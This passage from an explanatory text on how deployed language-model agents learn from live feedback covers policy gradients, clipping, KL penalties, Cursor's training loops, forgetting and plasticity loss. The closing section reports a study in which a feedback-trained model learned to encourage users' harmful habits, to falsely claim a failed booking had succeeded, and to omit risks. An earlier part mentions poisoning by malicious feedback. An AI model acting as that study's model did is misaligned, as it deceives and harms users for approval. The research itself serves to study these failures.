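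The right-hand side is an average over actions that the policy itself takes, so engineers can estimate it from logged requests:

| Outcome | Share of requests | Reward r | d log π(a)/dθ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown and accepted | 24% | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Shown and rejected | 36% | −0.25 | 0.4 | −0.10 |
| Nothing shown | 40% | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

The weighted average of the products is 0.24 × 0.30 − 0.36 × 0.10 = 0.036, as before. In a real model, all the network's weights take the place of θ, and the training software calculates a derivative for each one.

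The factor π(1 − π) makes a nearly certain policy slow to reverse. If Tab showed the suggestion 99% of the time and the chance of acceptance then fell to 10%, the gradient would be about −0.0015, a 24th of its size if Tab showed the suggestion 60% of the time. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run on simulated coding tasks that improved both the model's average performance and its best result from several attempts on tasks kept out of training. Researchers have worried that reinforcement learning makes language models repeat solutions they already favour, at the expense of variety, but this did not happen in that run.

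### Noise, baselines and large batches

In the Tab example, θ should increase, but only 24% of requests push it up, while 36% push it down. The products have a standard deviation of about 0.155, more than four times the gradient, so it takes about 1,850 requests to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient. When the chance of acceptance is 26%, just above the threshold, the gradient shrinks to 0.0024, and the same relative precision takes about 320,000 requests. Composer's reward is even harder to learn from, because one user reaction may follow hundreds of choices.

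Part of the noise is avoidable. Adding 1 to every reward would not change which policy is best, but it would raise the standard deviation to 0.54, so an equally precise estimate would need about 12 times as many requests. Designers therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward before calculating the update. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because the action probabilities add up to 1, so the baseline's contributions cancel out across actions. If the baseline is the average reward for the current state, the remainder estimates the action's advantage.

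In simulated training, the model can attempt the same task several times, and the group's average score can serve as the baseline. GRPO, a common method of this kind, subtracts this average from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Cursor leaves out the division because it magnifies trivial differences. Suppose three of four attempts score 1 and the other scores 0.98 because of its style. Dividing gives the slightly worse attempt an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had failed completely and scored 0.

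A live user normally sees one response to each request, so there is no group of responses to average over. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which reproduces the Tab method with open software, uses the reward itself as the advantage. It relies on clipping to keep updates small despite the extra noise.

### Limits on how far an update can move

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) applies clipping to the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, ρ. For an action with advantage A, it maximises

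min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where clip holds the ratio within the given limits. A common setting allows a fall of 20% and a rise of 28%. If Tab showed a suggestion with a probability of 60% and the programmer accepted it, that record stops raising the probability once it reaches about 77%. A rejection stops lowering it at 48%. Clipping limits what each record contributes, but the probability can still move further because records from other situations change the same weights.

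Another method subtracts a penalty for the distance between the new policy and a reference policy, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

J − β Σ π_new(a) log[π_new(a)/π_ref(a)]

β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. In the Tab example, if the reference policy shows the suggestion 60% of the time, the best new policy shows it 64% of the time when β is 1 and 87% when β is 0.1.

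The choice of reference matters more over a long deployment. If each update is penalised only for its distance from the previous version, small steps can add up. With β at 1, ten such updates would raise Tab from 60% to 87%, the same change as one update with a tenth of the penalty. A fixed reference, such as the version engineers tested before release, limits the total drift but also how far the agent can adapt.

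The system has to estimate the divergence from sampled text, which adds noise. Cursor rejected a popular estimator that works well when the two policies are close but becomes extremely noisy when they are far apart, when the penalty is needed most. RLinf used no penalty and instead chose a small step size to keep the model from losing what it had learned.

### Why old data mislead the update

The gradient formula averages over actions sampled from the policy being updated. Suppose engineers collect one batch while Tab shows the suggestion 60% of the time, subtract the average reward of 0.09 as the baseline, and keep reusing the batch without correction. By the time the model shows the suggestion 90% of the time, the correct gradient has fallen from 0.036 to 0.0135. The old batch still gives 0.036, and would do so however far the policy moved, so the updates don't shrink as they should.

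The old batch also contains no data on how people react to the new behaviour. If programmers tired of seeing so many suggestions and accepted only 20% of them, the expected reward would be −0.05, yet training on the old records would still push the policy to show more. Reweighting those records by the change in action probabilities would correct the first error but not this one.

Long responses make the problem worse because small differences in token probabilities multiply. If an update makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more likely. PPO for language models usually clips each token's ratio separately, which keeps the numbers manageable but only approximates the correction for the whole response.

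Training quickly also means that some data comes from older versions of the model. In Cursor's simulated training, some machines produce attempts while others update the model, so a long attempt can begin under one version and finish under another. Cursor sends new weights to the machines producing attempts while an attempt is still running, so later tokens come from a more recent version. It also never trains on the same prompt twice. Composer 2 routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the training system repeats the routing used when the model wrote the text.

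Such training can also fail for reasons other than old data. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* describes a test with 160 programming tasks that a model had already solved at least once in four attempts. With enough training, the success rate should approach 100% and stay there. Two public training recipes reached about 70%, but the asynchronous one collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks, and the synchronous one fell to 36% within two updates before recovering. This happened partly because the software repaired malformed tool calls, and training then rewarded those calls when the attempt succeeded. When Snowflake stopped rewarding them, the success rate held at about 80%. The remaining fixes concerned the training system. An operator could run the same inexpensive test before connecting a learning system to real users.

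### Cursor's two loops

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson and colleagues. Cursor's cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours allows 12 to 16 model updates a day, with 25 to 33 million requests per update if traffic is even. Because the method needs fresh data after each update, the length of the cycle probably limits learning more than the amount of traffic does.

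Cursor reports that Tab's acceptance rate rose by 28% but doesn't give the rates themselves, so the rise could be from 25% to 32% or from 40% to 51%. Cursor also doesn't show that live training was the only difference between the old and new models. A cleaner test would compare the learning model with a frozen copy of itself, as Sajeev and colleagues did with Microsoft's support bot.

RLinf's reproduction does not fill this gap. The team adapted Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report an acceptance when the user pressed Tab and a rejection when the user made another edit or waited ten seconds. The team had too few real users, so it used another language model to score the completions from 0 to 10. Training on about 3,000 Python examples raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.5 to 6.9, compared with 6.5 for a model about 20 times as large. Because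 the same kind of score served as both reward and test, the result shows that the small model learned to write completions that the scoring model rates higher, but not whether programmers would accept more of them.

Composer's update cycle takes about five hours because the model is larger and the interactions are longer. Cursor's tests before each release include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' work. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor uses live data because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. A simulated user who accepts every correct program would not teach Composer that people also dislike a long wait or an edit they didn't ask for.

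In Cursor's live comparison of versions of Composer 1.5, more edits stayed in place, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. The published account gives no sample sizes, margins of error, test length or starting rates. If one conversation in ten normally brought a dissatisfied follow-up, each version would need about 70,000 conversations for the margin of error to be as small as the 3.13% drop. Cursor has enough traffic for this, so the improvement may well be real. However, part of Composer's reward came from its edits, so lasting edits may be close to what the training directly encouraged. Counting bugs found months later would be a more independent test.

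Later public sources add little about the loop's results. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes new training methods but gives no new figures for live learning. In July, Cursor released Grok 4.5, trained jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens of Cursor use. This does not show that the five-hour loop continued, because usage data can train a new model without the frequent releases that keep data on-policy. SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

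### Learning from a user's next message

A single score for a long task gives little information about which step caused the result. If Composer called a tool that doesn't exist, received an error, and then finished the task with hundreds of valid calls, the final reward would barely reflect the mistake. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools. The same model with the hint acts as a teacher, and training moves the probabilities of the model without the hint towards the teacher's for that step only.

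Users often supply such hints themselves. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts them from conversations with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The system runs the model on a server and uses the next message in a conversation as feedback on the previous reply. A separate judge model scores the reply 1, −1 or 0. If the user has written "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns the complaint into a hint. Thanks or a repeated question usually produces only a score.

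The system uses the score directly as the advantage in a clipped policy-gradient update. A second part of the update uses the hint. At each position in the reply, the system takes the four tokens that the model originally gave the highest probabilities and compares those probabilities with and without the hint. For example, if the hint lowers the probability of a bold-text marker from 50% to 1%, the difference in log probability is −3.9. The system limits this to −1 so that one strange hint can't dominate the update. It also generates three hints and prefers the one under which the teacher's likely tokens overlap most with the model's own.

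In the main test, a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the users. It played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, all working with school mathematics problems. The student wanted homework that didn't look as though an AI had written it, so bold text and numbered lists counted as faults. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted friendly phrases. The user's first message in each session didn't reveal the preference. A method succeeded once the smaller model's first reply satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions.

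Wang and colleagues report the average number of sessions needed, over five runs:

| Method | One model shared by three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, an external memory | 14.5 | 15.1 |

When each user had a separate model, updating its weights was no faster on average than writing the user's preferences into a memory. For the student, weight updates took 19.2 sessions, while the memory system Mem0 took 13.4. An operator may still prefer weight updates for long-term use because they don't lengthen later requests, but memory entries are much easier to read and delete.

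With a larger model, the full method needed 12.5 sessions, but picking hints at random raised that to 16.1, slightly more than using scores alone. In a separate tool-use experiment without the limit on differences, replies grew until half were cut off at the maximum length, compared with a fifth when the limit was in place.

The system updated after every 16 samples, a much smaller batch than Cursor's, which contained billions of tokens. Such small batches worked because the simulated users followed fixed rules and objected whenever a reply broke them. Real people change their minds, overlook faults and stop answering, so a batch of that size would be much noisier. The session counts are therefore better evidence of which parts of the method help than of how quickly it would adapt to a real person.

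### Learning without a reward

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without scores. The method collects records of the model's attempts and has the model write general lessons from them. It then trains the model to act as it would with those lessons in its context, using a technique introduced in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026). The updated model makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

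In the training step, a frozen copy of the model serves as the teacher and sees both the situation x and the lessons e. The student sees only x and writes a reply. At each position, training reduces

KL(π_student(·|x) ‖ π_teacher(·|e, x))

The student writes the replies, so the data stay on-policy. Training on the teacher's replies instead led to a lower success rate and more forgetting of other skills. The server needs only the records of past situations, because the student writes one reply at a time and that reply doesn't have to be carried out.

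Dong and colleagues tested the method on two small text games, without real or simulated human users. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. The researchers withheld the rules, so the model had to infer them from the games' responses. They measured success on 128 new maps, averaged over ten runs.

On Frozen Lake, a model with 1.7 billion parameters succeeded 7.3% of the time at first, 23.8% with its own lessons in the input, and 31.1% after training. Lessons from a larger model helped less, raising success to 22.7% after training, perhaps because they described strategies that the small model couldn't carry out. On Sokoban, a different model went from 7.5% to 18.2% with lessons and 21.4% after training. Training on the raw records instead of the lessons left its success rate at 7.8%. The Frozen Lake model's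 replies shrank to about 70% of their original length by the third round.

The method needs no numerical reward, but the player still receives text feedback about success and failure, such as reaching the goal or falling into a hole. Many real tasks end without such feedback. The training step also cannot reject bad lessons. Two of the Sokoban lessons printed in the paper advise walking to the target and treating the box as an obstacle, although the player wins by pushing the box onto the target. The success rate rose anyway, probably because other advice, such as avoiding illegal moves, was sound. A deployed version would need an independent measure of success to identify harmful lessons.

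### One policy for everyone or one for each user

A shared policy learns from far more data than a personal one. Suppose a programmer generates 1,000 Tab requests a day, all in similar situations. At the precision used earlier, a personal policy would need about two days of requests to estimate the gradient for suggestions with a 40% chance of acceptance, but nearly a year for those with a 26% chance. A company with 500 such programmers would collect enough data for the 26% case in less than a day.

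In the OpenClaw-RL test, sharing one model among three users reduced the average from 15.0 sessions per user to 10.3. Part of this gain came from extra data, because the shared model had by then learned from about 31 sessions in total. The users' preferences were also easy to combine. One user wanted homework, another grading and the third comments, so the model could tell from the request which preference applied.

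Sharing a policy works worse when users want different things from the same request. Suppose half of Tab's users accept a kind of suggestion 40% of the time and the other half 10%. If a shared policy can't distinguish them, the average acceptance rate is 25%, exactly the threshold, so showing the suggestion and hiding it have the same expected reward. Separate policies would show it only to the first group and earn an extra 0.075 per request on average. The shared policy could do the same if its state included each user's past acceptances, much as Oralytics pooled everyone's records but took each person's recent behaviour into account.

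A shared model trained on one company's code could reproduce a private function or password for a customer elsewhere. A personal model avoids this privacy risk but concentrates information about one person, which Wang and colleagues warn makes it an attractive target for attack. Deleting the conversation logs might not help, since the weights may still contain what the model learned from them.

The designs also differ in how far a bad update spreads. At Tab's average traffic, a faulty shared policy would handle about 33 million requests in one two-hour cycle. A faulty personal policy harms only one user, but the operator has to test and monitor thousands of policies, each with little data to reveal a fault.

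Batch size also affects how easily an attacker can manipulate a model. When a personal model updates on 16 samples, one malicious correction is a sixteenth of the batch. An attacker would need 62,500 corrections to make up the same fraction of a shared model's million-sample batch, but a successful attack would affect every user. Wang and colleagues conclude that live learning needs stronger filtering to keep such feedback out of the training data.

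A shared policy is also cheaper. The OpenClaw-RL experiments used eight graphics processors to serve, judge and train one model with four billion parameters, and giving each user a full copy would multiply much of that cost. As a compromise, Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work in March 2026. A large company's own policy could learn its coding conventions from hundreds of programmers, and a bad update would affect only that company. A firm with five programmers would have too little data for this and would probably do better with the shared policy and a written memory of its preferences.

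## Keeping old skills and the ability to learn

Each of Cursor's updates starts from the previous update's weights. When an agent learns this way for months or years, its network can fail in two ways, even if the reward is sound. New updates can overwrite old skills (catastrophic forgetting), and the network can gradually lose its ability to learn anything new (plasticity loss).

### How new updates overwrite old skills

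Forgetting happens because different states share a neural network's weights. Suppose the help-desk assistant predicts the link's success rate as c for office workers and c + h for home users, where c and h are weights. Both weights start at 0.2, which gives correct predictions of 20% and 40%. While the office workers are on holiday for a month, the link's success rate among home users falls to 20%. Each update moves c and h by the same amount, so both end at 0.1. The prediction for home users is now right, but the one for office workers has fallen to 10%, although none of them wrote in and nothing changed for them. If they had kept writing in, their results would have pushed c back up. Forgetting is therefore mainly a danger for situations the agent no longer encounters.

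### How a network stops learning

A new network starts with small random weights. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that something about these initial weights makes learning easy, and that long training destroys this property. They found three changes that accompany the loss of plasticity.

Some units become inactive. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, and a common type outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the total becomes negative for every input, the unit always outputs 0 and its gradient is also 0, so training on those inputs can't make it active again. One test trained a small network on 800 versions of a digit-reading task, each with the pixels rearranged. Up to 25% of the network's units became inactive. With Adam, a widely used method for setting the size of updates, about 60% did.

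The weights also grow. Large weights can make the error change steeply in some directions and slowly in others. A step size small enough to be safe in the steep directions then makes little progress in the rest.

Finally, the units' outputs become less diverse. Dohare and colleagues measure this with the effective rank, exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ is the share of a layer's output that lies along direction k. If a layer of four units spreads its output equally across four directions, its effective rank is 4. If 97% of the output lies along one direction and 1% along each of the others, the effective rank is about 1.2, so the four units do little more than one could.

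These measures don't fully explain the problem. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, scored about the same as ordinary networks on all three measures but lost more plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as still unknown.

### Telling the two failures apart

To measure forgetting, an engineer tests the current network on an old task without further training and compares the score with the earlier one. To measure plasticity, the engineer trains a temporary copy of the network on a new task for a fixed number of steps and compares its score with that of a freshly initialised network, as in *AltNet*'s definition, or an earlier checkpoint trained in the same way. For example, a walking robot has forgotten if it slips on the first ice of winter but soon relearns how to cross it, and has lost plasticity if it still walks well on dry ground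 but can no longer learn to cross ice.

A falling reward doesn't show whether an agent has lost old skills or the ability to learn (plasticity), and it can have other causes. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks with noisy observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks. But in the most difficult noisy settings, agents failed mainly because temporal-difference learning was unstable, which resetting units would not necessarily fix.

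### The evidence for plasticity loss

To detect a decline in learning ability, Dohare and colleagues built a long series of equally hard tasks from 1,000 classes of photographs in the ImageNet collection. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. They trained a network on each pair with 250 passes through 1,200 images, then tested it on 200 new ones. The network was up to 88% accurate on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task its performance had fallen close to or below that of a linear model, which can learn only simple rules. With a well-tuned step size, performance rose before it fell, so a short test would have missed the decline.

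In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 classes of image, with five classes added at a time. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting could not explain any decline. It did better than a network retrained from scratch until it had 40 classes, but with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the retrained network's.

In their reinforcement learning experiments, Dohare and colleagues used PPO to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk. When the floor's friction changed every two million steps, standard PPO did well until the first change and then did worse and worse. On a floor with constant friction, performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. It had both forgotten a good way of walking and lost the ability to relearn one. Dohare and colleagues note that researchers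 typically stop such experiments after three million steps, about when this decline began.

Part of the collapse came from Adam's standard settings, which let a sudden large gradient cause a very large update. Better settings reduced the damage, but PPO still lost plasticity.

### What later work adds and disputes

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table that represents each token. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly it learned. At first, knowing other languages helped most models learn Vietnamese. Eventually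 every model began to learn it more slowly, though the effect was fairly small. The number of five-billion-token stages before the decline followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This is an extrapolation to a model three times as large as any they tested, and the models were learning to predict text. It may not hold for policy-gradient updates.

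The main dispute is over how much plasticity loss comes from sudden changes of task. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) object that most experiments switch abruptly between unrelated tasks, which real environments seldom do. When they blended each task into the next, they found much less plasticity loss. They argue that after a small change, the best weights are still close to the current ones, so ordinary training can follow them, whereas after a sudden change it may get stuck at a poor solution.

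Plasticity loss can also occur when the data change gradually or not at all. Dohare and colleagues found it in a small prediction task whose inputs changed slowly. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found it even when they mixed all eight languages from the start, so the data distribution never changed. It took 475 billion tokens of mixed training before Vietnamese became harder for the 27-million-parameter model to learn than at the first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Sudden change probably speeds up and worsens plasticity loss, but long training alone can cause it.

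Other recent work has looked for causes specific to reinforcement learning. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two mechanisms from theory, loss of rank and weakening gradients. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the spread of a PPO agent's random actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. Changing the amount of exploration may therefore also change how long the agent can keep learning.

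### Remedies and their costs

Replay mixes stored records into each update. In the help-desk example, old results from office workers would keep c from falling while those workers were away. Replay may also help plasticity. In small experiments reported in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) found that plasticity loss disappeared when a Transformer, the type of network used in language models, processed the stored records. They suspect that the Transformer was learning from the records in its input, as an agent with a written memory does.

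Its costs are the usual ones of keeping past experience: memory, privacy risk, and records that are off-policy and may be out of date.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps a summary of what mattered instead of the records themselves. After the agent learns task A, the method saves its weights θ* and estimates how important each one was. While the agent learns task B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

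L_B is the loss, or error, on the new task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the importance of weight i, measured as the average squared derivative of log π(a|s) with respect to that weight on data from task A. The penalty for changing a weight is therefore larger if that weight strongly affected the old policy's action probabilities.

The same principle would prevent the forgetting in the help-desk example. The prediction for office workers depends on c but not on h, so c has a positive importance and h has none. Training on home users then ends with c at 0.2 and h at 0, and both predictions are correct. This works because h is free to change. As tasks accumulate, fewer weights are free, so EWC protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn. In its basic form, it also stores two numbers per weight for every past task, which is eight billion numbers per task for a model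 with four billion weights. It also requires the boundaries between tasks to be identified.

Coursey and colleagues, who tested constrained policy optimisation on running robots in 2025, also tried six values of the penalty strength λ between 0.5 and 100. All six reduced forgetting, but stronger penalties did not consistently reduce it further.

Continual backpropagation, developed by Dohare and colleagues, addresses plasticity loss directly by resetting little-used units. It scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent data. At intervals, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to 0 so that the reset unit does not disturb the network's output. Units that were just reset are exempt for a while because they would otherwise score lowest. In the experiment with 100 classes,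 the method reset about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates, and plasticity loss disappeared.

On the 5,000th ImageNet task, a network with these resets reached its best accuracy in 10 passes through the data, while a network started afresh needed about 125. In the walking task with constant friction, resets combined with a small penalty on large weights kept the robot improving throughout the 50 million steps. However, the score depends only on current data. A unit that matters only in winter can look useless in summer, so the method may erase a skill the agent will need again.

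Another remedy adds a penalty for moving away from the initial random weights θ₀:

L(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

In *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025), this penalty helped an image classifier learn faster when it continued from earlier training, and it worked better than the ordinary penalty, which pulls weights towards zero. Both penalties can limit what the agent learns. On the walking robot, the ordinary penalty prevented collapse only when it was so strong that the robot kept a mediocre gait. Pulling towards the initial weights also makes it harder for the agent to keep what it has learned, because those weights contain no skills. An operator could instead pull towards the released checkpoint, which would protect its skills but not restore any plasticity it had already lost.

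Finally, the designer can add a new part to the network for each task and freeze the old parts so that later training can't overwrite them. However, the network grows with each task, and the agent has to know which part to use.

### Remembering a safety limit

An agent can forget how to earn reward safely while still remembering how to earn it. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, a 2026 benchmark study by Coursey's group, measured how well agents retained both skills in three simulations.

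The first used HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. Its reward increased with speed, but every step above 3.21 metres per second had a safety cost of 1. After each million steps, the researchers removed a leg or restored it, making eight stages. The second did the same with a four-legged robot that lost two legs at a time. In the third, a robot arm closed a tap, pushed a button and shut a drawer, then repeated the sequence, with two million steps per task. A coffee mug stood in its way, and the cost was the mug's tilt in degrees.

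The study compared eight methods. Some learn under a safety constraint, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and two that use a Lagrange multiplier. Others try to prevent forgetting. The group's own two methods are Safe EWC and CF-EWC. Safe EWC combines PPO and EWC with a reward of r − 5C, where C is the cost. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but gives less protection to weights associated with costly actions.

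In the table below, forgetting is the drop in reward when the robot returned to an earlier condition, relative to how much it had improved in that condition.

| Method on HalfCheetah | Final reward | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |
| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| PPO-Lag (Lagrange multiplier) | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 |
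| CPPO-PID (Lagrange multiplier) | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

PPO got the highest reward because it ignored the speed limit. CPO reduced the safety cost by more than 90% but forgot the most. Replay had a low safety cost mainly because the robot never learned to run fast, and replay ran out of memory on the other two simulations. Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost and little forgetting, but its reward was about a fifth lower than PPO's.

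Safe EWC's advantage over CPO in cost is uncertain. The standard deviation of its cost was 452, larger than the cost itself, and the study ran each method with only five random seeds. EWC's contribution is also unclear. Adding EWC to PPO left forgetting unchanged at 0.242, and the study did not test PPO with the penalised reward alone.

In a further test, the researchers moved the penalty from the reward to the training loss. The results matched those of PPO with EWC and no penalty to the last published digit. The researchers suggest that the other terms outweighed the penalty, but it probably had no effect, because the recorded penalty is a fixed number and adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient. A penalty in the reward changes the gradient by lowering the advantage of the actions that incurred it.

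Safe EWC was much less useful on the robot-arm tasks. Its safety cost was about a third of CPO's, but it succeeded only 14% of the time, compared with 85% for CPO. The size of the penalty may explain this. The running robot lost 5 points of reward per step for breaking the speed limit, while the arm lost 450 for a mug lying on its side. An arm that stays away from the mug avoids that loss but can't easily reach the button behind it. One of the Lagrange methods had an even lower safety cost but succeeded only 1% of the time.

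When the arm first moved from the tap to the button, CPO's violations rose sharply, although the rule about the mug had not changed. The policy had learned movements that reached the tap without hitting the mug, rather than a separate rule to keep the mug upright, and the button required different movements. This first spike could therefore mean that avoiding the mug did not carry over to the new task. The second spike, when the arm later returned to the button, is better evidence of forgetting because CPO had already trained on that task. Safe EWC showed no such spikes, but this may be partly because its arm rarely completed the task and so had fewer chances to hit anything.

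A deployed agent may therefore need stricter limits just after its task or equipment changes, even if it has operated safely for months. Tomashevskiy's method similarly tightens limits when it forecasts more risk.

Losing a leg is a more drastic change than ordinary wear, which made adaptation in the benchmark harder than usual. But the researchers also made it easier by telling the agents when each change happened. A deployed agent would have to detect the change itself, and if it did so late, EWC would protect the wrong weights. The study also penalized violations rather than ruling them out, so its results provide little evidence about systems in which a single violation is unacceptable.

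### Whether language models forget their safety training

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests through training, so later updates could weaken that behaviour too. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes how fine-tuning on harmless data can have this effect and classes it as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another. After training in any of the six possible orders, both models complied with more harmful requests than before. The researchers then added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task and tried two ways of training on them. The first taught the model to give the supplied answers, which were refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies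 to harmless ones. The second taught it to reproduce the original model's output scores on the same examples.

With the supplied answers, Mistral complied with harmful requests 51 percentage points less often than the original model, but it also refused harmless requests that looked suspicious 53 points more often. Matching the original model's scores changed both rates by only about 5 points. Training on the supplied answers therefore taught the model to refuse much more than it originally had, rather than just preserving its old behaviour. Scores on the three tasks remained similar when the researchers combined the two methods, so an operator who watched only task performance could miss a large rise in refusals.

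The way a model refuses harmful requests may affect how easily it forgets to refuse them. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to such requests began with the same few words. In their experiments, a model learned a stock refusal much as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence, with little connection to the user's request. They suggest that further training easily overwrites such a response, and propose teaching the model to explain why the particular request is harmful instead.

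When safety training used stock refusals, Mistral-7B gave harmful replies to 24% of test requests after that training and 87% after further fine-tuning. When it used tailored explanations, the figures were 11% and 70%. The second model remained safer, but its rate rose by almost as much, so most of the benefit came from its lower starting rate. The same was true of Qwen2.5-7B. Tailored explanations clearly slowed the increase only in the third main comparison, where the rate rose by 26 points instead of 38. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead changes the safety training so that small later shifts in the policy reduce safety less. In its tests on Mistral and Qwen, this preserved more of the safety score during later fine-tuning.

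Updates from live rewards may damage old skills less than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning when both reached similar performance on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the new and original policies, measured on the new task.

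Suppose a model solves a task by one method 9% of the time, by another 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Reinforcement learning that rewards both methods equally can reach full success while keeping their 9-to-1 ratio, which gives a divergence from the original model of ln 10, or about 2.3. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the rarer method leads to a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. The size of reinforcement learning's advantage is in dispute. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning forgets far less than people think.

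None of these experiments updated a model from the reactions of live users, so they can't show how fast an agent like Composer would lose its safety training. Its operator can measure this by giving every new version the same harmful requests, along with harmless ones that look similar, and comparing both refusal rates with those of the first release.

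## When learning changes the people or markets that supply the reward

An agent that learns from people can change them. If one of its actions makes a user easier to please, later rewards rise, and learning favours that action just as it would favour a more useful one. This requires only that higher rewards tend to follow the action, so it can happen even if nobody intends it and the agent has no concept of influence.

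### A recommender over two evenings

Suppose a video app shows a user one video on each of two evenings and gets a reward of 1 for each video the user finishes. The user initially finishes documentaries 60% of the time and celebrity gossip 50%. Seeing a documentary on the first evening doesn't change these rates, but seeing a gossip clip narrows the user's taste, so that on the second evening the user finishes gossip 80% of the time and documentaries 20%.

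Two documentaries, which suit the user's existing taste, earn an average of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Two gossip clips earn 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, the most of any combination. An agent that learns action values will therefore open with gossip, although the user would have preferred a documentary. The help-desk assistant opened with a question for the same reason, since the question rarely solved the problem at once but made the next reply more successful. The reward does not distinguish between learning about a customer and narrowing a viewer's taste.

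With a discount factor of γ, showing gossip first is better if 0.5 + 0.8γ > 0.6 + 0.6γ, which means γ > 0.5. A contextual bandit would show the documentary because it ignores later rewards. But its operator can bring back the incentive to narrow people's tastes by comparing versions of the app over a longer period. Over ten evenings, a version that always shows gossip earns 7.7 and one that always shows documentaries earns 6.0, so an ordinary A/B test would favour the gossip version.

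### A language model that singled out vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave the first controlled demonstration of this problem in language models trained on user ratings. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A training method called KTO then made the approved replies more likely and the others less likely, and the updated model held the next round of conversations.

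The conversations covered four situations:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and approved of replies that gave it. The model learned to encourage them.
- In travel booking, the booking tool failed, but the user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as though nothing had gone wrong.
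- Some users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the risks, because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.
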